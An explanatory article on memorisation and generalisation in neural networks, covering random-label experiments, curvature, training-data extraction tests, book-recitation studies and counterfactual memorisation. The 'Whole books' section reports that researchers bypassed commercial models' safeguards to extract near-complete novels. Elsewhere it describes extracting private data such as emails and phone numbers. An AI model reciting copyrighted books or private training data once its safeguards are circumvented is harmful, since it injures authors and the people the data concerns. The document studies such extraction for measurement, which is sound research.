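# Memorisation and generalisation in neural networks: where stored examples and brittle features lie, and how to find the boundaries

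## What do memorisation, generalisation and precision mean in a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples with known answers and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the outputs less wrong. The trained network may then give a right answer because it has learned a pattern that also holds for examples it wasn't trained on, which is generalisation, or because it has stored the particular examples it was trained on, which is memorisation. Large networks do both, and you can't tell from a correct answer alone which one produced it.

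### Networks, loss and data

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who wants to predict whether a mango is good from its colour and softness, each a number between 0 and 1, based on mangoes tasted earlier. Each mango is then a point in a square, and a classifier (a function that gives every possible input a label) marks off the part of the square that counts as "good". In a neural network, the weights determine the classifier, so changing them moves the boundary of that part.

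A neural network is made of layers, each of which multiplies its input numbers by a grid of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Most language models behind chatbots are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, so the model can use a noun when it processes a pronoun twenty words later. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

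The loss measures how wrong the output is. Language models normally use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, takes a small batch of examples, calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves every weight a little in that direction.

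Researchers hold back some examples as test data to check how well the trained classifier works. The share of training examples it gets wrong is its training error. Researchers care more about the true risk, which is the probability of a mistake on a fresh example. They can't compute this directly, so they estimate it with the test error, the share of test examples the classifier gets wrong. The difference between true risk and training error is the generalisation gap. This approach assumes that old and new examples come independently from the same population, called the training distribution. If the shopper moves to a country with different mangoes, the inputs are out of distribution and the old test error is no longer a reliable estimate of the true risk.

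### The random-label experiment

Statisticians long took a perfect fit to the training data as a warning sign. Theorems supported them by showing that the generalisation gap is small, with high probability, when a learning method can choose only from a class of classifiers with limited capacity, meaning a limited ability to fit arbitrary labels. Large networks fitted their training data perfectly and still did well on test data. This could still be consistent with the theorems if training reached only a modest part of what the network could express.

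Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that hope. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so one frog might be labelled a ship and the next a horse. With no pattern connecting pictures to labels, a network can get the training labels right only by storing them. They then trained ordinary image networks on this data without changing the settings.

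| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true / random labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% / 100% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 99.82% | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% / 100% | 52.39% | 10.48% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy. A network can therefore reach nearly the same training accuracy whether it has learned to recognise frogs or has learned nothing about them. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.20% of a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories, again without retuning. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted pictures of pure noise, and began to converge on these sooner than on real pictures with random labels, perhaps because two noise images lie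 further apart than two photographs of cats.

Experiments with partly random labels are more informative about ordinary models. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. A network can evidently use whatever pattern remains and memorise the rest in the same set of weights.

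Regularisation, meaning techniques intended to discourage overfitting, does not explain the difference. Random cropping of the pictures together with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, but the network already generalised well without them. With weight decay, Inception and the MLPs still fitted the random labels, although AlexNet did not. Size alone is also provably enough for memorisation, because a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, at 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the Inception network.

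The experiment shows that fitting the training data is not evidence that a network has learned rules. It doesn't show that a network trained on true labels fits them by memorising, and the test scores are evidence against it. The experiment also doesn't refute the older theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that these guarantee a small gap between training and test performance when capacity is limited, but don't rule out that a method without the guarantee may also do well. Researchers still dispute why gradient descent so often finds weights that generalise. The popular answer is that it has a built-in bias towards simple solutions, but in their view no theorem connects this bias to generalisation.

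Even a network that memorises random labels can learn something general about the pictures. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that such a network's weights align with the principal components of the data, the directions in which the pictures vary most, and that this can help when the network later trains on new pictures.

### From recitation to rule

When an experimenter assigns labels at random, it is clear which answers the network memorised, but in language there is no such clear line between memorised and generalised answers.

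Memorisation and generalisation lie on a spectrum. Verbatim memorisation, at one end, is the ability to reproduce a training text exactly, or nearly so, as when a model recites a passage after being given its opening lines. A fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" lies further in. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show why the two categories don't separate cleanly: the model must have met this specific piece of information, but the fact isn't tied to any sentence in which the model met it. Irregular verbs also combine the two. A model can't derive "went" from "go", so it has to store the form, but it can then use "went" in new sentences, overriding the usual rule. The online essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* makes the same point with the penguin, which is unlike other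 birds: storing the exception can protect the rule for the rest. A rule is at the other end of the spectrum. For example, adding "-ed" gives the past tense even of a newly coined verb.

Some evidence suggests that this range is real. Merullo and colleagues studied OLMo-2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights and public training data. They removed the components of certain MLP weights that mattered little on average across a large sample of text. The model then kept only 3–16% of its original accuracy at reciting memorised passages, 74–86% at recalling facts from its weights alone, 93–99% at answering questions with the source text in the prompt, and 95–106% at logical reasoning, where some scores improved.

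Arithmetic doesn't fit this ordering. It kept 66–74%, less than the facts did, even though addition is a very general rule. The model may have memorised many sums, or exact calculation may need weights that few other tasks use; Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The ranking shows only how sensitive each task is to this edit, so a general rule could rank low if the mechanism behind it is easily disrupted.

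Comparing training and test performance works perfectly for placing a behaviour on this range when the labels are random, but it fails for text from the internet, because copies of the same passage can end up in both sets. *Dmitry's Koan*, an essay on how to interpret networks, gives the example of a quotation from a niche novel that fans have posted a few dozen times. Suppose there are 40 copies, and a developer sets aside a random tenth of all documents for testing. The chance that at least one copy ends up in the test data is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 98.5%, and nearly all the others stay in the training data. A model that stores the quotation then does better on both sets, so the gap between them stays near zero and the recitation counts as generalisation.

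Deleting duplicates from the training data helps only partly. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites work in which models pieced memories together from partly overlapping passages, which a search for exact copies would miss. It also describes how test questions leak into training data, so a high score may reflect recall. A narrow gap between training and test performance is therefore only weak evidence against memorisation, although a wide gap is good evidence for it.

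### Region, precision, fragility

People sometimes describe memorised material as located in a "high-precision, fragile region" of a network. The phrase has no established technical meaning, and its terms are ambiguous.

A region can be either a weight region or an input region. A weight region is a set of weights, neurons or directions in weight space that someone can alter or remove together. Weight space has one axis per weight, so a network is a single point in it, and a direction is a way of changing many weights at once in fixed proportions. An input region is a set of similar inputs on which the model behaves the same way, such as a patch of the mango square. Suppose the shopper once had a superb mango that was brown and mushy. A classifier that memorises this mango may add a tiny island marked "good" around its point and keep its sensible boundary everywhere else. The island is a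 small input region, but only experiments on the weights can show whether a small weight region produces it.

"High precision" has three meanings, the oldest of which concerns how finely the weights must be set. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber contrasted sharp minima of the error, whose weights "have to be specified with high precision", with flat minima, where many weights can be given roughly. They chose a tolerable error and defined a box around the trained weights within which all the weights can move at the same time without the error exceeding that limit. A weight needs many digits if its edge of the box is short. The sum of the negative logarithms of the half-edges gives the number of bits needed to describe the weights, and they argued that networks with shorter descriptions should overfit less.

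Numerical precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each weight. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different values, and four bits allow 16. Rounding weights to fewer bits is called quantisation. A weight stored in 16 bits may well need only three of them.

Loss precision is the smallest difference in a model's error that an observer chooses to count when describing what the model does. *Dmitry's Koan* notes that a table of which words tend to follow the previous two or three accounts for most of the improvement in loss between an untrained network and a modern language model. At low loss precision, this table would count as an explanation of the model, which is absurd. At the highest precision, an explanation would have to cover every stored quotation and every accident of training. Each memorised item improves the loss very little, so it matters only at high loss precision.

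A network is fragile if a small change to its weights or input causes a large change in its behaviour. Merullo and colleagues offer what they call a simplified view of why memorised examples are fragile. If a model has stored one exact point, disturbing either the input or the weights that handle it breaks the match, and the loss rises sharply. A model can also be fragile to one kind of change but not the other. For example, an image classifier that relied on a faint background texture could still work after heavy rounding of its weights but fail when someone crops the picture.

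### Curvature, with one weight

Curvature puts a number on fragility to weight changes. Imagine a network in which only one weight can move, and plot the loss against it. Training has brought the weight to the bottom of a valley. At the bottom the slope is zero, so for a small move d the rise in loss depends on how quickly the slope steepens, which is the second derivative, or curvature, h:

rise in loss ≈ ½ × h × d²

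If one weight changes by d = 0.01 and the curvature is 1, the loss rises by ½ × 1 × 0.0001 = 0.00005, too little to notice. With a curvature of 1,000, the same change raises the loss by 0.05. If the loss is the cross-entropy on a single token, this lowers the right token's probability from 0.80 to about 0.76.

The formula can also be solved for how far a weight can move before the loss rises by a given amount, which shows that weights with higher curvature must be set more precisely. If the loss may rise by no more than 0.00005, the weight with curvature 1 can move by 0.01 in either direction, and the weight with curvature 1,000 can move by about 0.0003. The second weight therefore needs roughly five more binary digits to specify.

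*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla) uses the same formula to choose which weights to delete from a network. Deleting a weight of size u moves it by u, so the predicted increase in loss is ½ × h × u². Deleting a weight of 1 with curvature 0.001 should raise the loss by 0.0005, while deleting a weight of 0.1 with curvature 1 should raise it by ten times as much. In a network with 2,578 free weights that read handwritten digits, deleting the weights with the smallest predicted increase first did far less harm than deleting the smallest weights first.

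The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the error is roughly quadratic near that minimum, and that deleting several weights raises the error by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. In the digit network, the predicted error matched the measured error until about 800 weights, some 30%, had been deleted, and then the two diverged. Dropping the last assumption means tracking how every pair of weights interacts, which takes a matrix of about 6.5 million entries for a network of that size. For models with billions of weights, researchers therefore use approximations such as Fisher information and K-FAC.

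Curvature also depends on which examples the loss is measured on. If a direction has curvature 1,000 on one example and zero on the other 9,999, its average curvature is 0.1, so the loss can rise steeply along that direction for a memorised example while staying almost flat for the data as a whole.

High curvature does not prove memorisation. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) stresses that flatness depends on how the weights are scaled. If a weight is expressed in units that make its value ten times larger, its curvature falls a hundredfold, but the network still computes the same function. Even after correcting for scale, a sharp minimum does not necessarily mean memorisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) applied sharpness measures that are unaffected by such rescaling to VGG-19, an image network, trained on CIFAR-10. The best-performing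 models in each condition sat at sharper minima than the baseline.

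## How can one tell whether a model can recite a training text?

Before looking for the weights that hold a memorised text, a researcher has to show that the model can reproduce it. The usual test is to give the model the beginning of a training passage and compare its continuation with the rest of the passage. This test uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it can reveal an input region (the set of prompts that lead the model to the text) but not a weight region (the weights that hold the text).

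### The extraction test

A tester takes a passage from the training data and splits it into a prefix and a suffix. The model receives the prefix and generates as many tokens as the suffix contains. If the output matches the suffix, the tester counts the passage as extractable. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues call this method discoverable extraction in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024). The extraction rate is the share of extractable passages in a large sample. Developers often report this rate when they release a model, but it depends heavily on how they set up the test.

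Most tests use a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each, or about 38 words, according to Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) in *Extracting books from production language models*. Others use 32 tokens for each. A longer prefix raises the number of passages the model recites, because it gives the model more text to identify the passage by. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) found this with prefixes of up to 400 tokens in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*. The increase was smaller when the suffix was a four-token name such as "United States of America", which a model can complete without much prompting. A longer suffix lowers the number, because a single wrong token prevents an exact match.

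Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, looked for the fewest prefix tokens that still produced the same 32-token continuation. In Pythia and StarCoder, two families of language models with public training data, 16 or fewer of the original 32 prefix tokens were often enough. The models therefore don't always need the complete prompt to recite a text, which counts against the idea that every memorised text can be recited only from a tiny, fragile region of inputs.

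The result also depends on how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prefix always gives the same output. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, sometimes from only the 40 most probable candidates. Most extraction tests use greedy decoding because one run is enough, but it can miss a memorised text. Hayes and colleagues give an example from the model Pythia 12B. Under greedy decoding, the model reproduced the first 36 tokens of the suffix, then chose a wrong token because it ranked the right one second. Given the right token there, it would have ranked every later token of the suffix first. When sampling from the top 40 tokens instead, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

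The tester must also decide how exact the match has to be. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. In the Pythia example, the edit distance between the greedy output and the true suffix was 16% of the length in tokens, so the passage fails an exact test but passes one that tolerates 20%. Chen and colleagues compare the two texts position by position and record the share of tokens that agree. This measure is strict, because one word dropped near the start shifts everything after it and can give a nearly perfect recitation a score close to zero.

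### How many attempts does it take?

Hayes and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a probability. A language model generates one token at a time, so the probability p of the whole suffix is the product of the probabilities of its k tokens, each calculated from the prefix and the true tokens before it:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

If a user draws n independent samples, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At least one succeeds with probability

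1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To succeed with probability q, the user needs at least log(1 − q) / log(1 − p) samples, where p is the chance that a single sample succeeds. The user can calculate p from the model's probabilities for the suffix tokens without drawing any samples, which takes no more computation than a greedy test. To check the formula, Hayes and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed success rates agreed with it.

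Suppose a model gives each of 50 suffix tokens a probability of 0.98. The whole suffix then has a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, and 11 samples give a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the suffix has a probability of about 0.005, and it takes 135 samples to have an even chance of seeing it.

| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token suffix | Samples for a 50% chance | Samples for a 99% chance |
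|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.364 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 9 | 58 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 135 | 892 |

Greedy decoding reproduces all three suffixes, since a token with a probability above one half is always the most probable. A greedy test would therefore class them all as memorised, although the suffix in the top row is about 70 times as likely to appear in a sample as the one in the bottom row. The probability of sampling a whole suffix also falls quickly with its length. At 0.98 per token, it is 0.52 for a 32-token suffix and about 1 in 24,000 for a 500-token suffix.

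Hayes and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which are part of Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With enough samples, the rates reached maximums of 9.04% and 16.07%. The greedy rate is too high an estimate for a user who samples only a few times. On Pythia 2.8B, the share of passages with at least an even chance of appearing approached the greedy rate only after more than 17 samples per passage.

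The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same dataset, but a lower rate under sampling, regardless of the number of samples.

A model sampled often enough will eventually produce any text by luck, so Hayes and colleagues ran the same calculation on 10,000 emails that Pythia was not trained on. They counted an email as extracted if it had at least a 10% chance of appearing. The rate for these emails was effectively zero up to 50,000 samples and stayed below 1% after that, while the rate for training emails exceeded 5%. Luck can therefore explain only a small part of the measured extraction, although the two collections may also differ in how much routine text they contain.

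The calculation also works for models that don't write from left to right. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which fill in a text over a series of steps. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the correct tokens, each taken at the step where the model fills that token in.

### Text a model could have guessed

A model can complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" without having memorised any document that contains the sentence, because the name is a common placeholder. If the sentence is in the training data, an extraction test still counts it as memorised. Boilerplate and numbered lists cause similar false positives.

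Tiwari and colleagues propose a correction called prior-aware memorisation. They divide a suffix's probability after its own prefix by its average probability after other prefixes drawn at random from the training data. Suppose a suffix has a probability of 0.3 after its own prefix. If it averages 0.1 after other prefixes, the ratio is 3 and the suffix is simply common. If it averages 0.0001, the ratio is 3,000 and this particular prefix makes the suffix much more likely. Tiwari and colleagues count a sequence as memorised only if the ratio exceeds a threshold and the suffix is also likely enough to appear in practice (a probability above 0.01 for four tokens, or 0.0001 for 50). They set the ratio threshold separately for each model, using suffixes known to be easy to predict.

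The tests covered two families of models, OPT and Llama, and used 5,000 random prefixes for each suffix. In the largest models, 55–90% of the sequences that an ordinary test counts as memorised failed the new criterion. Failure rates were highest for four-token names. "Saginaw Bay", after a mention of a tributary, scored 2.9, while "South Atlantic Sea Zone", in a fragment of markup, scored 4,052. Even among 1,000 longer passages that each occur only once in the training data, about 40% failed.

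The method needs no retraining, so it takes much less computation than measuring counterfactual memorisation, where researchers compare models trained with and without an example. The two measures correlated at 0.71 across 50 passages in a small GPT-2 model. But the ratio measures how much a suffix depends on its prefix, which is not quite the same as whether the model has stored it. A model may have stored a slogan word for word and produce it after many different prefixes, which lowers the ratio. Conversely, a model can follow a simple rule to continue a list that has reached item 42 with "item 43, item 44", but the ratio is high because that suffix is improbable after a random prefix.

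Text that is routine in a narrow field can also look specific to its prefix, because a sample of 5,000 prefixes has only about a 10% chance of including a context that makes up one in 50,000 of the data. Tiwari and colleagues warn that their threshold doesn't guarantee a fixed false-positive rate. The 55–90% is best read as the share of recitations that don't depend much on the particular prefix. The model may still have stored some of them.

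In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier examine the passage itself to separate text a model can guess, such as a numbered list, from text it recalls. They start with passages for which a Pythia model, given 32 tokens (the prefix), produces exactly the next 32 (the suffix). They class a passage as guessed if the suffix continues a repeating or counting template, or if it shares at least half of its wording with the prefix on a standard measure of overlap, and they class the rest as recalled. One guessed passage is drawing code in which each line repeats the previous one with higher numbers, and the training data contain only two copies of it. One recalled passage, from a news article about an airline pilot, has 783 copies.

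To see whether this division corresponds to anything inside the model, they trained small image-recognition networks to sort passages into guessed, recalled and non-memorised, using the model's attention weights, which record how much each position in a text draws on each earlier one. The networks' F1 score, which combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of a class's members that the network finds, was at least 89.0% for every class. With an older taxonomy, which separates passages with more than five copies from the others, the worst class scored 64.7%. The older taxonomy has a fourth class, which makes the task harder but doesn't explain the gap. After a correction for chance, the new taxonomy scored 83.6% and the best four-class taxonomy they tried scored 63.7%.

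The scores are weaker evidence for two mechanisms than they appear to be. Repetition between prefix and suffix largely defines the guessed class, and it also produces diagonal stripes in the attention weights. The image networks may therefore have learned to detect repetitive text, regardless of how the model completes it. The experiments also cover only Pythia models.

### Near copies in the training data

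The older taxonomy's worst class contained passages that the model could recite even though they had five copies or fewer and followed no obvious template. Dentan and colleagues suspect that models may only appear to memorise passages from so few exposures. They cite Huang, Yang and Potts, who found that most such passages follow a less obvious template or have approximate copies elsewhere in the training data.

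Approximate copies of a text are known as fuzzy duplicates. Gan and colleagues trace the term "mosaic memory", for piecing a text together from fuzzy duplicates, to a 2024 study by Shilov and colleagues. If a model can do this, the number of exact copies understates how often the material appeared in its training data, and researchers must also search for fuzzy duplicates before claiming that it memorised a text from one exposure. Random strings avoid this problem because they have no fuzzy duplicates. Dentan and colleagues cite a study in which such strings had to appear at least a few dozen times before a model memorised them.

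Tiwari and colleagues varied the mix of exact and near copies of made-up sentences in a training set of 1,000 sequences. The mixes ranged from 180 near copies and no exact ones to 60 exact copies and no near ones. A near copy shared only 20% of its tokens with the original. With 25 sentences and seven mixes, they trained 175 small models, plus comparison models that had the near copies but not the exact ones. A model's ability to produce the sentence depended more on the exact copies when there were more of them and fewer near copies, as one would expect if near copies can partly stand in for exact ones. However, exact copies increased whenever near copies decreased, so one can't tell from this experiment how much of the effect came from each.

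Gan and colleagues describe two studies in which removing repeated sequences from the training data reduced recitation and made privacy attacks less successful. But to prevent a model from reciting a text, a developer may have to remove paraphrases and partial quotations of it as well as exact copies.

### Size, repetition and prompt length

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini and colleagues found, mainly with GPT-Neo models, that a model recites more training text when it is larger, when the text appears more often in the training data, and when the prompt is longer. Later work supports all three trends but has changed how researchers interpret them.

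Chen and colleagues compared 20 models from six families, using greedy decoding and 300,000 passages of each type of text. Within a family, the share of passages that a model recited rose with model size, roughly as a power law. Between families, the rates differed by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder, which was trained only on program code, recited nearly 10% of passages, while the first generation of OLMo recited the least. The third generation of OLMo recited a smaller share than the second at the same size, although it is more capable. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its larger training corpus. A smaller share of a larger corpus can be just as many passages, so a lower rate doesn't show that a model has stored less.

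Code, formulas and other text with a strict grammar made up about three quarters of what the Pythia models recited, and a model may be able to guess much of this text. Ordinary prose made up a larger share of what larger models recited, rising from 5.5% in Pythia 1B to 8.6% in Pythia 12B, and from 21.9% in the smallest OpenLLaMA model to 28.1% in the largest.

Greedy tests understate the effect of model size in one way and overstate it in another. They miss text that a model would produce on repeated sampling, and Hayes and colleagues found that the gap between greedy and repeated-sampling results widened from 7.7 percentage points in Pythia 2.8B to 13 in Pythia 12B. But they count text that the model could have guessed, and Tiwari and colleagues found that the share of recited text that passed their prior-aware criterion generally fell as models grew. Larger models thus recite more partly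 because they store more and partly because they are better at predicting text in general. The two studies used different models and data, so they don't show which correction is larger.

When Hayes and colleagues tested phone numbers that occur several times in Pythia's training data, more copies led to more extraction, but greedy decoding also missed more of what could be extracted. Chen and colleagues found that models had memorised some passages made of rare tokens and couldn't recite some made of common ones, so token frequency alone doesn't determine whether a model can recite a passage.

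### Whole books

A test with 50-token suffixes can't show whether a model holds scattered passages or a complete work. Cooper and colleagues studied this question in 2025 with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. El Zein, Kumar and Henderson describe and reuse that study's method in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). The method moves a 100-token window through a book ten tokens at a time, calculates the probability of the end of each window given its beginning, and keeps the windows where this is at least 0.001. A book of 100,000 tokens gives almost 10,000 windows. To reach even this threshold with a 50-token suffix, a model must give the right token a probability of about 0.87 on (geometric) average.

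Some models' weights contain nearly complete books. Ahmed and colleagues report that Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to reproduce all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word from a short opening. They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested four commercial models on 13 books in August and September 2025. They supplied only the first sentence or two of a book and asked for continuations, often hundreds of times. They counted a stretch of text only if it had at least 100 matching words in the right order, with only small gaps. Exact matching would have been too strict for passages this long. In *The Catcher in the Rye*, for example, Grok 3 wrote "kick" where Salinger has "bang" and then continued correctly.

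| Model | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered | Longest passage from that book, in words | Longest from *Frankenstein* | Longest from *The Hobbit* | Longest from *A Game of Thrones* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 8,732 | 8,835 | 1,091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 448 | 571 | 138 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 275 | 1,816 | 836 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 474 | 205 | 0 |

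Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most combinations of model and book yielded 10% or less, but even 4.0% of the Harry Potter book is about 3,200 words.

To recite a passage this long, a model must rank the right token first at almost every position. At the usual 50 tokens to 38 words, 6,658 words come to about 8,760 tokens. If the model gave each correct token a probability of 0.98, the chance of sampling them all correctly would be about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Ahmed and colleagues had the models always take the most probable token, so the small uncertainties didn't accumulate.

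The developers of these models don't publish their training data, so one can only infer that the books were in it. Matches of thousands of consecutive words are too long to be plausibly explained by chance. As a control, the models were also tested on the opening of *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four had finished training, and none could continue it.

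The percentages can't be used to rank the models or to represent books in general, because Ahmed and colleagues chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, used different settings for each model, and mainly reported the best run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 recited text only after the researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards. GPT-4.1 then refused to continue at the end of the first chapter of the Harry Potter book, so its 4.0% is a lower limit on what it had stored. Starting runs with the openings of later chapters could extract other memorised text.

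GPT-4.1's output for *A Game of Thrones* contained no passage that counted as extracted, but it described a pale shape among the trees and the fight between Ser Waymar and the Others in different words from the book's. Ahmed and colleagues found that output from all four models often kept a book's characters, themes and plot where it did not reproduce the wording. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from a few examples, but an extraction test would score such output as zero even if the model had learned the scene only from that book.

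## How much of a model depends on single training examples?

An extraction test can't show whether a model learned a scene from the novel itself or from hundreds of reviews that retell it. To find out, researchers compare models trained with the text to models trained without it.

### With and without the example

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, made this comparison for image classifiers, and Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended it to text. The counterfactual memorisation of a training example x is

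mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

Performance on a picture is the share of networks that label it correctly. If 95% of the networks trained with a picture label it correctly, and only 20% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.75. A typical picture might get 99% and 97%, for a score of 0.02, because a network can learn to label it from other pictures of the same class.

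Training is partly random, so comparing a single pair of networks gives little information about x. Estimating one score with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 training runs, so doing this separately for each of 50,000 pictures would take about 5 million runs.

Feldman and Zhang avoided training separate networks for each picture by training each network on a random 70% of the data and using the same networks to score every picture. Out of 2,000 networks, about 1,400 will have trained on a given picture and about 600 won't. In the example above, 1,330 of the 1,400 and 120 of the 600 label the picture correctly, so its score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.017. To score the next picture, the researchers regroup the same 2,000 networks by whether they trained on that picture.

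The shortcut slightly changes what the score measures. If a picture has only one close match in the data, 30% of the subsets lack that match, and the picture then looks more unusual than it is in the full set. The score is also an average over many networks, so it describes how a training procedure handles x but can't show whether a particular network has stored x or identify a region of the weights.

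The average counterfactual memorisation score over all training examples is roughly the gap between training and test accuracy, because an example that a network never saw is equivalent to a test example. Each example's score therefore measures how much it contributes to this generalisation gap.

### What image classifiers memorise

Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (50,000 training pictures in 100 classes) and 4,000 on MNIST (handwritten digits). Pictures with memorisation scores near 0 were clear, typical members of their class, while those with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled.

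High scores were common except on MNIST. About 32% of ImageNet pictures scored 0.3 or more, and 18,099 CIFAR-100 pictures (36%) scored above 0.25. Removing the 32% from ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by about 2.6. This suggests that the high-scoring pictures are not mostly mistakes and useless oddities. Feldman and Zhang think removing random pictures probably lowered accuracy less because most of them are easy, so the network can do without them.

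To see where the lost accuracy came from, they also calculated the same difference for test pictures. The influence of a training picture on a test picture is how much more accurate networks are on the test picture when the training picture was in their data. They looked for pairs from the same class in which the training picture had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test picture by at least 0.15.

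| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test pictures in these pairs | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
| Test pictures with only one such training picture | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test pictures depended on a single training picture. When Feldman and Zhang removed the training pictures in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which made up at most 2% of the training set, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test pictures fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost. So the memorised pictures helped almost only with the few test pictures that closely matched them.

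Some of this benefit comes from how people assembled the datasets. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those showed similar-looking things from separate sources. This fits Feldman's theory that a network has to memorise rare kinds of example to do well on them.

The scores depended little on the type of network. Mostly the same CIFAR-100 pictures had high scores across four designs of image network, and the overlap was smaller between networks whose accuracy differed more.

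Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that was 720 times faster, in which they trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its earlier layers fixed, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 pictures then scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. The earlier layers had already been trained on every picture, so leaving one out when retraining the last layer didn't remove what they had stored about it. Measuring an example's full effect requires leaving it out from the start of training.

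### Scores for text

For text, Zhang and colleagues measured performance as the share of a document's tokens that match a model's top prediction, given the true tokens before them. They used about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections: news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia. For each collection, they trained 400 models of about 112 million weights, each on a random quarter of the documents, so on average a given document was used to train 100 models and left out for 300. Using 400 models was enough for stable results, since the rankings from separate groups of 96 models already agreed closely.

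Text with an unusual form scored highest. In the news collection, an announcement in capital letters scored 0.65 and a recipe 0.58. A report about a Texas school that withdrew a student's suspension scored 0.28. A notice about stock options, one of many that differ only in the company and the prices, scored 0.04.

A document can score low either because every model does well on it, since similar text is common, or because every model does badly on it, including those trained on it. Zhang and colleagues found many badly formatted and foreign-language documents in the second group. Documents of intermediate difficulty had the highest scores.

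At some point in training, 99.5% of the news documents scored above 0.1, but only 15% scored above 0.2. The average score must have been about 0.165, because accuracy on the news collection was 47.6% in training and 31.1% on held-out documents. These models went through their training data 60 times and began to overfit after about five passes, so the results don't show that language models generally memorise something of nearly every document.

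Single documents usually had almost no influence on held-out text, and the exceptions were mostly copies. The strongest pair Zhang and colleagues show is two identical articles whose URLs differ only in "http" and "https". Training on the first raised accuracy on both by 0.378. Two slightly differently worded reports of the same ice hockey game had an influence of 0.067, and the researchers could see no connection between documents when the influence was below 0.02. Documents with memorisation scores above 0.4 tended to have less influence on held-out text, perhaps because many were low-quality text containing nothing a model could use elsewhere.

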